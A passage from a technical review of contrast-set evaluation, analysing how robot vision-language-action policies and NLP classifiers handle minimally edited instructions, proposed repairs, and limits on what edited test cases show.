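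Even without the old object in the scene, the policies failed in 60% of trials, so its presence does not explain all the failures, either. In more than a third of trials, they never touched the requested object. In some of these cases, the policies may still have been repeating movements from training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood.

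Fang and colleagues also tried π0.5 on a physical arm, with three possible tasks in each scene. They gave it 20 demonstrations of one task and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each of the other two. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the 20 demonstrations were for Coke, and the arm went for the correct can in 19 of the 20 trials that asked for Sprite or Fanta. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, the 20 demonstrations were for the middle cup, and the arm took that cup in 15 of the 20 trials that asked for the left or right one. The movements were about equally easy in both scenes. The results probably differ because the cans look different, while the cups can be told apart only by position.

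A robot policy can also learn a whole sequence of actions as a habit. After training to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, π0.5 often still put the apple first when the instruction reversed the order. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the policy often added the banana anyway. A test that checked only whether the apple was on the tray would have counted those trials as successes.

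### A familiar instruction in a changed scene

In RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues kept the instruction and swapped the positions of objects, as in the earlier example of the red and green balls. They fine-tuned nine policies on all 75 training tasks and tested them at four levels: the trained cases, a changed layout, a changed instruction, and both changes together. The table gives π0.5's intent scores, which measure whether the policy attempts the right thing at each stage.

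| What the instructions turn on | Trained cases | Objects moved | Instruction changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Colour, size and shape | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Routes and orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Negation, conditions and order | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

π0.5 had the highest average of the nine. After the swap in the spatial scene, six of the others had an intent score of exactly zero, including π0, which had scored 98.2% on the trained cases. Zero is more informative here than a merely low score. A policy that chose blocks at random would sometimes pick the right one, so these six must have gone for a wrong block every time, presumably the one in the old place.

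When both the layout and the instruction changed, the same six policies scored between 2.6% and 46.4%. These scores are higher than with one change, although two changes should be harder. They probably reflect the same habit of going to the old location, which the second change can make correct again, as the earlier Lingbot-VLA example suggested.

π0.5 coped better when objects that differed in colour or shape changed places, scoring 77.5%, than when it had to work out a spatial relation afresh. That agrees with what happened with the cans and the cups.

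Even on the trained cases, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only about 6% of the time on average, compared with 97.1% on the standard LIBERO tasks. Its training settings may partly explain this. But each of RoboFollow's training scenes allows several tasks, so a policy that identifies its task mostly from the picture has little information about which one to do.

The instruction edits for routes gave the most lopsided results. One edit changes "avoid passing over the red slab" to "pass over the green slab", which requires the same movement because there are only two routes. π0.5 completed 81.3% of the trained cases but none of the edited ones, and no policy completed more than 2% of the edited cases. These edits are harder than an ordinary rewording because the policy has to infer that avoiding one slab means crossing the other. Most of the policies still earned about 30% of the intent credit, which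 they could get by picking up the correct slab and then taking the wrong route.

A small physical test adds weak evidence for the same conclusion. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, and four of those six successes came from a single instruction. Guo and colleagues note that the two sets of instructions were not matched, so the new ones may have been harder.

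### Objects in places where they never stood in training

Swapping objects changes the whole layout. Withholding particular pairings of object and place during training is a more controlled method. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, did this in a simulator with five household objects, a table with five regions, and instructions such as "grasp the mug". Each object stood in three regions during training and in the other two only at test time. Training therefore covered every object and every region, but not every combination.

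SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, grasped the requested object in 44% of trials with familiar pairings and in none with withheld pairings. The arm ended within 5 cm of the requested object in every trial with a familiar pairing, but in only 2% of trials with a withheld one. It grasped a different object in 31% of the trials with withheld pairings.

SmolVLA could evidently tell which of three known places held the mug, but it had trouble when the mug was in a fourth place, even though it had already practised grasping other objects there. This suggests that it wasn't finding the mug by its appearance. Poor motor control is unlikely to explain the result, since objects in the withheld places were no harder to reach. However, the experiment covers only one small policy.

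Emukpere and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a second experiment, in which they scattered the objects more and more widely. SmolVLA's success fell from 90% when each object stayed within a region of 4 by 6 cm to 2% when it could be anywhere on the table. This evidence is weaker because the share of trials in which the arm grasped anything also fell, from 98% to 12%. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time. Much of the loss therefore comes from trouble locating and grasping objects, whatever the instruction. Training on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 did not help SmolVLA and raised π0.5's success only from 4% to 6%.

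Zhou and colleagues reported the same kind of collapse in LIBERO-PRO in 2025. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 scored above 90% on standard LIBERO but lost nearly all of that success when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5 on the Goal suite, which still succeeded 38% of the time with moved objects, while the other two models fell to zero.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the standard scores to memorised sequences of movements, and some of their examples support this. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when told to do both in one instruction. Other examples are less useful as test cases. In one, they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup but still asked for the salad dressing, and the arm picked up the soup. None of these policies has a way to refuse, so there is no correct behaviour for an evaluator to score.

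### Where policies hold up

Some edits do less damage. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained five policies on physical robots. On each of two robots, a policy learned 15 simple tasks, such as putting the blue cube in a basket or pushing a cube into a marked area, from 100 demonstrations per task. They then tested it on 12 combined tasks it had never practised, such as pushing the block that is not red into the area on the right.

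A smaller robustness test used six tasks, four simple and two combined, that π0.5 already did fairly well on the two-armed robot. Each instruction was reworded or the white tablecloth was replaced with a brown one, and each version was run ten times.

| Task | Original | Brown tablecloth | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple tasks | 90% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Put exactly two red cubes in the basket, one with each hand | 60% | 40% | 40% |
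| Lift a bowl and pour beans into it from the brown dish | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Average of all six | 78.3% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Rewording the instructions did not lower success on the simple tasks. On the two combined tasks, successes fell from 11 in 20 to 6 in 20 in total, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. It is reasonable to suspect that rewording affects combined tasks more, but this test does not establish it.

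The steady results on simple tasks are consistent with the failures on LIBERO-CF. A new tablecloth and a reworded instruction both leave the correct behaviour unchanged, so a policy that repeats a habitual behaviour regardless of the instruction passes. The rewordings also kept the words for colour, shape and number. Testing whether π0.5 uses the word "blue" would require asking for a different cube in the same scene, which this test did not do.

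The robot never practised the combined tasks, so it can rely less on habit and has to get more from the instruction. The wording could therefore matter more. Li and colleagues found the same relationship in simulation, where rewording hurt performance only when success depended on the instruction. Alternatively, π0.5 may have been barely managing these tasks, in which case any disturbance might have made some trials fail.

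Without any rewording, the combined tasks were already much harder than the simple ones. On the one-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded in 94.3% of trials of the simple tasks that test language and 46.2% of those that test movement. On the combined tasks it succeeded in 15.8%. Wu and colleagues estimate how much of the failure comes from combining skills with the formula

share = (average score on the separate skills − score on the combined task) ÷ (1 − score on the combined task),

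where the scores give partial credit and any negative value counts as zero. For π0.5 the share averaged 73.7%.

The formula overstates the problem somewhat, because errors add up over a sequence even when combining the steps adds no difficulty. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of two steps 80% of the time it tries, but can attempt the second only after completing the first. It gets 80% of the credit for the first step and 64% for the second, or 72% overall. The formula would attribute 29% of its failures (0.08 ÷ 0.28) to combination. π0.5's share is well above that, so it probably also has real difficulty combining steps.

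InstructMove reports more encouraging results on language. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on simulated scenes that always contained several plausible targets, using only 100 demonstrations per task. π0.5 reached the requested object more often than the other three when the instruction named a category or an attribute. It did nearly as well with categories missing from the training data as with familiar ones. So a policy can connect a new word with a new object when its training scenes force it to use the instruction. On spatial relations, π0.5 had no clear lead over GR00T N1.7 or Motus, a world action model, and Zhao and colleagues regard these relations as a central bottleneck.

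The wheeled robot that Anwar and colleagues tested is another exception, since it followed changed routes better than reworded instructions.

### Habit and instruction inside the policy

A policy that ignores a new instruction might not have encoded it. *Encoded but Not in Control* tested this explanation on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal activity, in this case which object the instruction names. The probes identified the named object almost every time, even though the arms mostly reached for another one.

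This shows that the policy does not lose the object's name altogether, but it is weak evidence of understanding. The probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction contains the name, so finding "BBQ sauce" there does not show that the policy has connected the words with the bottle. In one example, π0.5's attention from those words stayed on the tomato sauce, the object from the old task, and the arm picked it up.

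Two further measurements suggest what fine-tuning does. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5's internal representations of instructions grouped by the object named. Afterwards, in the middle layers, they grouped mainly by scene. When the model calculated movements, the words also contributed much less than the images or the robot's own position, accounting for about 26 to 28% on LIBERO and 10% on the physical robot. The researchers state that neither measurement establishes a cause.

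Ji and colleagues altered the policy's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changed. They propose that the network's representation of the image contains one marker for the object the policy usually handles and another for the object the instruction names, and that the arm goes to the object with the stronger marker. In their account, an unaltered policy goes to the usual object because the marker for the named object is too weak.

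To measure the markers, they showed a policy one scene with two instructions. Let A be the requested object and B the habitual one. D(A) is the representation of A's part of the image minus that of B's part when the instruction asks for A, and D(B) is the same difference when the instruction asks for B. Then

I = [D(A) − D(B)] ÷ 2 and U = [D(A) + D(B)] ÷ 2.

I is the part that reverses when the instruction changes, and U is the part that stays the same. In one layer of OpenWAM, a world action model, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U had a length of 26.1. This ratio exaggerates the strength of the habit, because U contains both the habit and any difference in how the two objects look.

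They then tested two interventions, neither of which involved training, on LIBERO-CF tasks that require picking up an object. OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0% when they added 32 times I to the requested object's part of the representation. It rose to 50.8% when they instead shifted both objects' representations along U, so that the habit's marker moved from the old object to the requested one.

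This is much better evidence than the probes give, because changing the signal changed what the robot did, but it still leaves some doubt. The researchers had to know which part of the image held the requested object, so the intervention also supplied the answer. The shift along U may also have made the requested object resemble the old one inside the network, although averaging U over many scenes should have removed much of that effect. The experiments covered only world action models built on one family of video generators, so competition between markers is a plausible but untested account of VLAs such as π0.5.

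RoboFollow suggests that habit is only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues tested the vision-language model inside π0.5 with 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one of their scenes. After fine-tuning, the model answered three correctly. About half of the trials corresponding to its correct answers still failed. So π0.5 often fails to understand the scene, and when it does understand, it does not reliably make the right movement.

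### Repairs and their scores

If habit outweighs the instruction, one remedy is to amplify whatever the instruction contributes. Fang and colleagues do this while the robot is running, without changing the policy's weights. At each step they compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and combine them as

a = a(without) + ω × [a(with) − a(without)].

Suppose the arm would move 2 cm left, towards the old object, without an instruction, and 1 cm left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 1 cm right. With ω = 1 the arm still moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3, which triples the shift, it moves 1 cm right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, because larger values made the arm less accurate. The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy given a blank instruction or, with better results, from a separate policy trained on images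 alone.

Ji and colleagues instead strengthen the instruction's marker through training, using linear-decodability supervision (LDS). They take recorded images of a scene, pair them with alternative instructions, and mark where the requested object is. During training, a simple classifier has to locate that object from the network's internal activity, while the policy continues to train on its original demonstrations. They discard the classifier afterwards. The method needs no demonstrations of the new tasks, which is useful for published datasets whose original scenes no longer exist. In OpenWAM, the training raised the length of I from 3.4 to 14.1 but barely changed its direction, as their explanation predicts.

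The table compares the two repairs on LIBERO-CF. Ji and colleagues also list a score for SAM, another method for π0.5.

| Policy | Repair | Completes the new task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Guidance with a blank instruction | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Guidance with an image-only policy | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0.5 | SAM | 47.8% | – |
| LingBot-VA | None | 12.3% | 48.1% |
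| LingBot-VA | LDS | 29.8% | 28.9% |
| OpenWAM | None | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| OpenWAM | LDS | 65.1% | 11.4% |
| InternW0-Δ | None | 23.5% | 60.5% |
| InternW0-Δ | LDS | 74.6% | 12.3% |

Guidance is better at suppressing the old task than at producing the new one. When guided with an image-only policy, π0.5 completes the old task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the new one only 8.5 points more often. In the remaining trials, it completes neither task.

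On RoboFollow, guidance made π0.5 worse. With ω at 1.5, its intent score on trained tasks in one scene fell from 93.6% to 43.6%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training scenes. On LIBERO, a policy without an instruction defaults to one familiar task, so subtracting the movement it produces without an instruction removes that habit. A RoboFollow scene has up to 16 trained tasks, and without an instruction the policy has no basis for choosing among them, so subtracting its movement mostly adds noise. Guidance therefore corrects a particular habit but doesn't improve the use of language in general.

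Several other remedies failed or helped only partly on the same RoboFollow scene. Guo and colleagues built a policy on Qwen3-VL. The model answered 19 of their 20 questions correctly, but the policy's intent score was only 6.3% after objects changed places. Training the policy on questions and answers alongside the demonstrations did not help, and neither did LangForce, a training method meant to strengthen the link between instructions and movements. Giving π0.5 five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised its score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both layout and instruction changed, but its score stayed at about 32% when only the instruction changed.

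The most obvious remedy is to demonstrate the alternative tasks, and this can work with surprisingly few examples. On a physical robot, Fang and colleagues gave 20 demonstrations of each habitual task to π0.5 and varied the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks. The table shows totals across the four alternatives, with ten trials of each.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
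|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone, and combining them with guidance helped most. Ji and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale. After they trained OpenWAM on RoboTwin-IF demonstrations of several tasks per scene, its success rate in unseen scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

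InternW0-Δ's 74.6% should be interpreted cautiously because its training included marked images from LIBERO-CF's own scenes, with the new instructions, whereas the unrepaired policies had never seen those instructions there. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the training with some scenes left out. In those scenes, InternW0-Δ completed 67.7% of the new tasks and OpenWAM completed 49.6%. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to other scenes in the same simulator, at least for InternW0-Δ.

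The method also worked on a physical two-armed robot. The demonstrations showed only a red button being pressed, and the test instructions were to press the green or the blue one. OpenWAM and LingBot-VA succeeded in none of their ten trials before LDS and in all ten afterwards, while InternW0-Δ improved from four successes to ten. Choosing between buttons that differ only in colour and position is simple, but the policies had learned from the demonstrations to ignore that choice.

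After the repair, policies fail more often at handling the requested object than at choosing it. OpenWAM touched the requested object in 90.3% of LIBERO-CF trials and completed the task in 65.1%. The training can also damage existing skills. In RoboTwin-IF's placement tasks, LingBot-VA gripped an object properly in 95.2% of trials before LDS and in 64.4% after it. OpenWAM's success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%, while InternW0-Δ's stayed about the same, at 96.0% before and 96.8% after. It is therefore worth rerunning the original cases along with the edited ones after this kind of repair.

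## How far a result carries beyond the tested cases

A repaired policy that does well on LIBERO-CF may still fail on untested instructions. Its score covers 50 tasks in a few familiar scenes, and users will probably ask for other tasks.

### What a failure and a pass each show

A single failure can show that a model does not follow the task in at least one case close to the original, provided that the expected answer for the edited case is correct and repeated runs rule out chance. A pass shows much less, because nobody can write every possible edit of a case, and the edits tested may have missed a fault.

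Gardner and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound on how well a model matches the correct answers near the original cases. Adding cases to the same sets can only lower consistency or leave it unchanged. A model that gets three cases in a set right may fail a fourth, but a set that already contains a failure still counts as failed if the model gets the next case right. Average accuracy on the edited cases could rise, though, because the next edits might be easier.

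Consistency is an upper bound, so it is informative only when it is low. The 2020 parser's consistency of 17.3% shows that it did not handle prepositional phrases well, but a consistency of 98% would have ruled out very little.

No finite test can prove a model correct, and Gardner and colleagues say this applies to contrast sets as well as to ordinary and adversarial test sets. An ordinary test set does, however, allow an estimate for untested items, because its items are random draws from the benchmark distribution. A model that scores 900 out of 1,000 would probably get between 88% and 92% of all such items right. An expert's edits are not random draws from any defined population, so no similar calculation applies to the edits the expert didn't write.

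A program that generates edits at random defines a population of edits. If a model passes 100 of these edits without a failure, its failure rate on the program's edits is probably below 3%. This estimate does not apply to edits the program cannot make.

An ordinary test set gives a precise estimate of performance, but only for a population missing the same kinds of cases as the benchmark. A contrast set can reveal failures on those missing cases, though its estimate is less precise.

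### How the mix of edits can reverse a ranking

An average over edited cases also depends on how many edits of each type the evaluator wrote. Suppose two models take a test with two types of edit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 90% | 70% |
| Order of events changed | 50% | 65% |
| Average if 80% of the edits change a number | 82% | 69% |
| Average if 20% of the edits change a number | 58% | 66% |

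The same two models swap rank between the last two rows because the mix of edits changes. Model A leads whenever number changes make up more than 43% of the edits.

The same can happen with real results. Ji and colleagues report that, before any repair, the world action model InternW0-Δ completed 23.5% of the new tasks in LIBERO-CF and LingBot-VA completed 12.3%. But on the tasks whose target was only a background object in training, LingBot-VA completed 39.7% and InternW0-Δ completed 24.0%. The overall averages weight the benchmark's four groups of tasks equally. LingBot-VA would rank first if the background-object tasks counted for more than about 56% of the average and the other three groups shared the rest equally.

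Reporting results separately for each type of edit is safer than combining them into one weighted score. If one model leads on every type, no choice of weights can reverse the order. If different models lead on different types, an evaluator who wants a single ranking needs a reason for the weights, such as a record of how often users make each kind of request. Without such a record, the evaluator can at least fix the weights before running the models.

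### Predicting performance in new settings

Anwar and colleagues make a narrower claim for contrast sets than people who present them as a test of whether a model will generalise beyond its benchmark. They assume that their original test set represents the domain they care about. If it doesn't, the edits can't correct it. For example, small changes to an instruction about pushing blocks won't show how a robot deals with doors.

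Real settings also differ from the benchmark in many ways at once. Liao and colleagues list camera position, wording, table height and the starting positions of the robot and objects among the things that vary. Edits that change only one of these at a time may miss a failure that appears only when several change together.

To show that contrast sets predict performance elsewhere, researchers would have to test many models on the ordinary test set, on the contrast sets and in new settings, such as unfamiliar homes or real users' requests. The contrast sets would be useful for prediction if they improved on the forecast from the ordinary score alone. A correlation between contrast-set scores and results in new settings wouldn't be enough, because better models tend to do better on everything.

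Several robot studies supply parts of such a comparison:

- *X2Real* (2026) tested four policies in simulation, under conditions like those in training and under randomised ones. All four did worse under the randomised conditions, so there is a gap to predict.
- *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict how policies would do with new backgrounds, distracting objects and new target objects, then compared the predictions with physical trials. They agreed closely, except that every policy did so badly with new objects that the trials could hardly separate them.
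- *RoboArena* (2025) collects comparisons of pairs of policies from evaluators at many sites, on a wide range of tasks. Its rankings would be a good target for prediction.

None of these results shows whether a contrast-set score would have predicted them.

For text, one early study has enough data for a rough check of how far results carry. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise IMDb film reviews to reverse the opinion without making unnecessary changes. They trained five kinds of classifier, from simple word-based ones to the pretrained language model BERT, and also tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

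For five classifiers trained on 3,400 unedited reviews, accuracy on the original test reviews has a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on Amazon reviews, 0.82 with accuracy on tweets and 0.87 with accuracy on Yelp reviews. Accuracy on the edited reviews has lower correlations of 0.66, 0.76 and 0.82, respectively. With only five models, any correlation below 0.88 could be due to chance, so these results do not settle which test set is the better predictor, but they give no sign that it is the edited reviews.

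### When edits remove misleading correlations

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical argument about what edits can do to a dataset. It starts from the idea that a single word should not reveal the answer to a question about language. For example, "amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews, but "not amazing" is unfavourable, so a competent reader considers the context. The paper calls a task a competency problem if, for every word, each answer is equally likely among the examples that contain that word.

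Human writers spoil this balance. As a simple model of how, suppose people draw examples from a balanced pool with two possible answers. Whenever a certain word appears with the less expected answer, they throw the example away with probability r and draw again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the expected answer is then

1 ÷ (2 − r).

The share is 50% when r is 0 and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it.

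Suppose someone edits a random sample of these examples and works out the new answers. Under the assumptions below, the edited examples are balanced for a given word in only three situations: the originals were already balanced, every edit adds or removes the word, or the edits change the answer half the time, which is the only practical aim of the three.

A small calculation shows why one half is the right share. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "romantic" are favourable, and the edits leave that word alone. If an edit reverses the opinion with probability s, the share of favourable reviews among the edited ones is

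0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s.

This is 50% when s is one half and 20% when s is 1, so at s = 1 "romantic" has become a sign of an unfavourable review.

The result applies to the edited cases on their own. If the evaluator keeps each original with one edit that reverses the answer, the shares of 80% and 20% average to 50%. A complete contrast set of this kind is therefore balanced for every word the edits leave unchanged, but not necessarily for the words they add or remove. For example, if writers reverse opinions mostly by adding "terrible", that word becomes a reliable clue to the answer.

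The proof assumes that the words in an example are independent, and that whether an edit changes a given word is unrelated to whether it changes the answer. Real edits change the answer by changing particular words, so they break the second assumption almost by definition. The researchers say that human edits cannot realistically meet these conditions, and offer the result as a guideline that editors should change the answer about half the time, avoid tying the change to particular words, and count the words afterwards.

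The guideline was tested on two of the contrast sets from 2020. In the BoolQ edits, the answer changed 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly all the detectable links between single words and answers disappeared. In the IMDb edits, the answer always changed, and the links were about as common as before. These results fit the theory, but two datasets are too few to confirm it.

Other researchers reject the starting point. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares two words in "the pizza was amazing". Both may be more common in favourable reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the link with "pizza" is misleading. Counting words does not reveal this difference. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should matter, as the writer of a contrast set does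 for every edit. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like "amazing", which partly determine the answer, are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza".

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that balancing single words is not enough to stop a model from relying on shortcuts. In its example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then misclassify "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove this shortcut, but balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn from. A contrast set can therefore rule out the shortcuts its writers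 thought of and still miss others.

### Training on edited cases

Kaushik and colleagues collected their edited reviews mainly for training. They trained each classifier on 3,400 original reviews, and then again on 1,700 originals and the edited versions of those 1,700. The table gives test accuracy with each training set.

| Classifier | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
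| Support vector machine | 54.3 → 87.3 | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 48.2 → 91.2 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 59.6 → 92.0 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 61.1 → 92.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 86.1 → 95.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Training on edited reviews improved the classifiers' scores in other domains in nearly every case, but it improved their scores on edited reviews much more. ELMo's score rose 31 points on edited reviews and did not rise on Amazon reviews. After such training, a high score on the edited cases is a poor guide to performance in other domains.

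Edited reviews have regularities of their own. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the Bi-LSTM only on edited reviews, it got 89.1% of edited test reviews right but only 62.5% of the originals. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Models trained on machine-written edits did better on most outside datasets than models trained on human-written ones, but the latter scored higher on human-written edited tests, perhaps because the training and test edits were so alike.

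*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs to the training data improved generalization no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust on difficult examples. The paper still recommends edited pairs for testing.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for why training on one kind of edit may not help a model handle another. Suppose a training pair changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking", and the answer changes with it. Only the verb differs, so a model learns to rely on verbs. It may then give less weight to numbers and miss an edit from "two" to "three".

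To test this, they sorted crowd workers' edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy on three types of test edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Originals and word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Originals and insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
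| Originals and phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other kinds of edits, probably because phrase replacements include many kinds of change. Training on one kind of edit can also improve accuracy on another. On BoolQ, training on word replacements raised accuracy on edits to quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

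With the number of examples fixed, including more types of edit raised Joshi and He's accuracy on MNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied texts. They also found that the edits had strengthened an old shortcut, because hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data. On MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% after training on the edited data.

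There is some evidence that training robots on alternative instructions carries over to new places. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from existing recordings of robots driving. Where a robot had turned right into a hallway, for example, a model that reads images and text might generate an alternative instruction to go left to a door. A simple policy trained on commands such as "turn left" then produced a few steps of the matching movement. This added different instructions and movements for the same view to the training data without any new driving.

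Glossop and colleagues tested their trained policy on 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a public park. It succeeded 27% more often than the same kind of policy trained without the added instructions. They presumably mean percentage points, because they also describe the gain as roughly a doubling. For a robot arm, the success rate doubled when other objects on the table made several tasks plausible, but hardly changed when the task was obvious from the picture.

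The gain came even though human judges rated only about 70% of the generated instructions as correct. But following instructions better did not remove other weaknesses. On six of the navigation tasks, success fell from 63% to 37% when a person walked in front of the robot.

### New scenes and new kinds of edit

In 16 unseen grasping scenes, which Ji and colleagues tested with 20 runs per instruction, OpenWAM's success rose from 11.05% to 47.76% after training on RoboTwin-IF. In the 15 scenes where the instructions named different objects, not just different arms, it rose from 7.2% to 44.9%. The policy had evidently done more than memorise its training scenes.

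But the same pipeline produced the training and test scenes, using one library of objects, one set of sentence templates and the same six axes of variation. The policy was trained to choose objects by colour, position and rank, then tested on the same kinds of choice in new arrangements. The result is therefore good evidence about new scenes but weak evidence about new kinds of edit. A stronger test would leave one axis, such as choosing by rank, out of training and then measure the policy's performance on it. Joshi and He's experiment suggests that the gain might be much smaller there.

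Ji and colleagues also tested their repaired policies on LangGap, a benchmark that changes the object, destination, spatial reference or action in LIBERO scenes. "New scene" can mean several things, so the table shows success on cases with different degrees of novelty.

| Policy | Starting positions used in the repair | New starting positions | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 69.1% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
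| OpenWAM | 65.4% | 64.7% | 39.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 14.8% | 24.8% | 25.0% |

The groups contain different tasks, which may be why LingBot-VA did better on the new ones. For the two stronger policies, moving the objects made little difference, but an unfamiliar scene lowered their scores by over 20 points. Readers would miss this difference if a report said only "held-out cases", so evaluators should state whether training left out the starting positions, the scenes, the objects or the type of edit.

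### Published test items in training data

Gardner and colleagues chose not to provide contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. But they cannot prevent a test from being used for training once it is public. Developers may train on it deliberately, or a language model's training data may include it by accident. A model that has memorised an original and all its edits will pass the whole set but may still do badly on a closely related problem, as Llama 3.1 8B did after training on the Alice problem.

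The remedy is to write new edits of the same originals after the model's release. If a model gets 95% of the published edits right but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the published items. For most text benchmarks, writing a hundred new edits takes about five hours at most. The new edits should include some types that the published set lacks, because a developer may have trained on similar edits without copying any item. *Competency Problems* also suggests using different processes to make the training and test edits.

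Physical scenes are harder to leak into training data than text, but simulated ones are easy to copy. Developers already fine-tune policies on LIBERO's scenes. Generating alternative instructions for those scenes is a reasonable way to build a better robot, so evaluators can't treat it as cheating and can only choose a test that the training did not cover.

### Whether people would give the edited instructions

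An unnatural edit can still expose a real fault if people understand it. For example, a robot arm might ignore "farthest" in a clumsy sentence about the phone farthest from the robot and choose its usual object instead. Naturalness matters more when the evaluator wants to predict how often users will see such failures, because a policy could fail on a phrase that nobody uses, or pass every tidy edit and still fail on the way people talk.

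Kaushik and colleagues tried to measure how far their edits differed from ordinary text by training classifiers to tell edited cases from originals. BERT identified edited film reviews 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One worker changed a "highly fascinating" film into a "highly expected" one, which reverses the opinion but is odd phrasing. For SNLI, no classifier beat guessing by more than about 3 points. This may be because SNLI's sentences are shorter and simpler. It doesn't mean the edits are realistic, since crowd workers also wrote the benchmark's original hypotheses.

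For robots, Anwar and colleagues suggest that small edits are an easy way to find further realistic cases. This is plausible when an edit changes the robot's destination from the sofa to the bookshelf, but less so when it mechanically swaps two nouns and the instruction becomes "put the plate on the cup".

An evaluator can get natural wording by showing people the scene and the intended result, then asking what they would tell the robot. Their sentences will differ in several ways at once, so they won't form minimal pairs. The evaluator could use these sentences to estimate how often the robot fails, and use the controlled edits to find out why.
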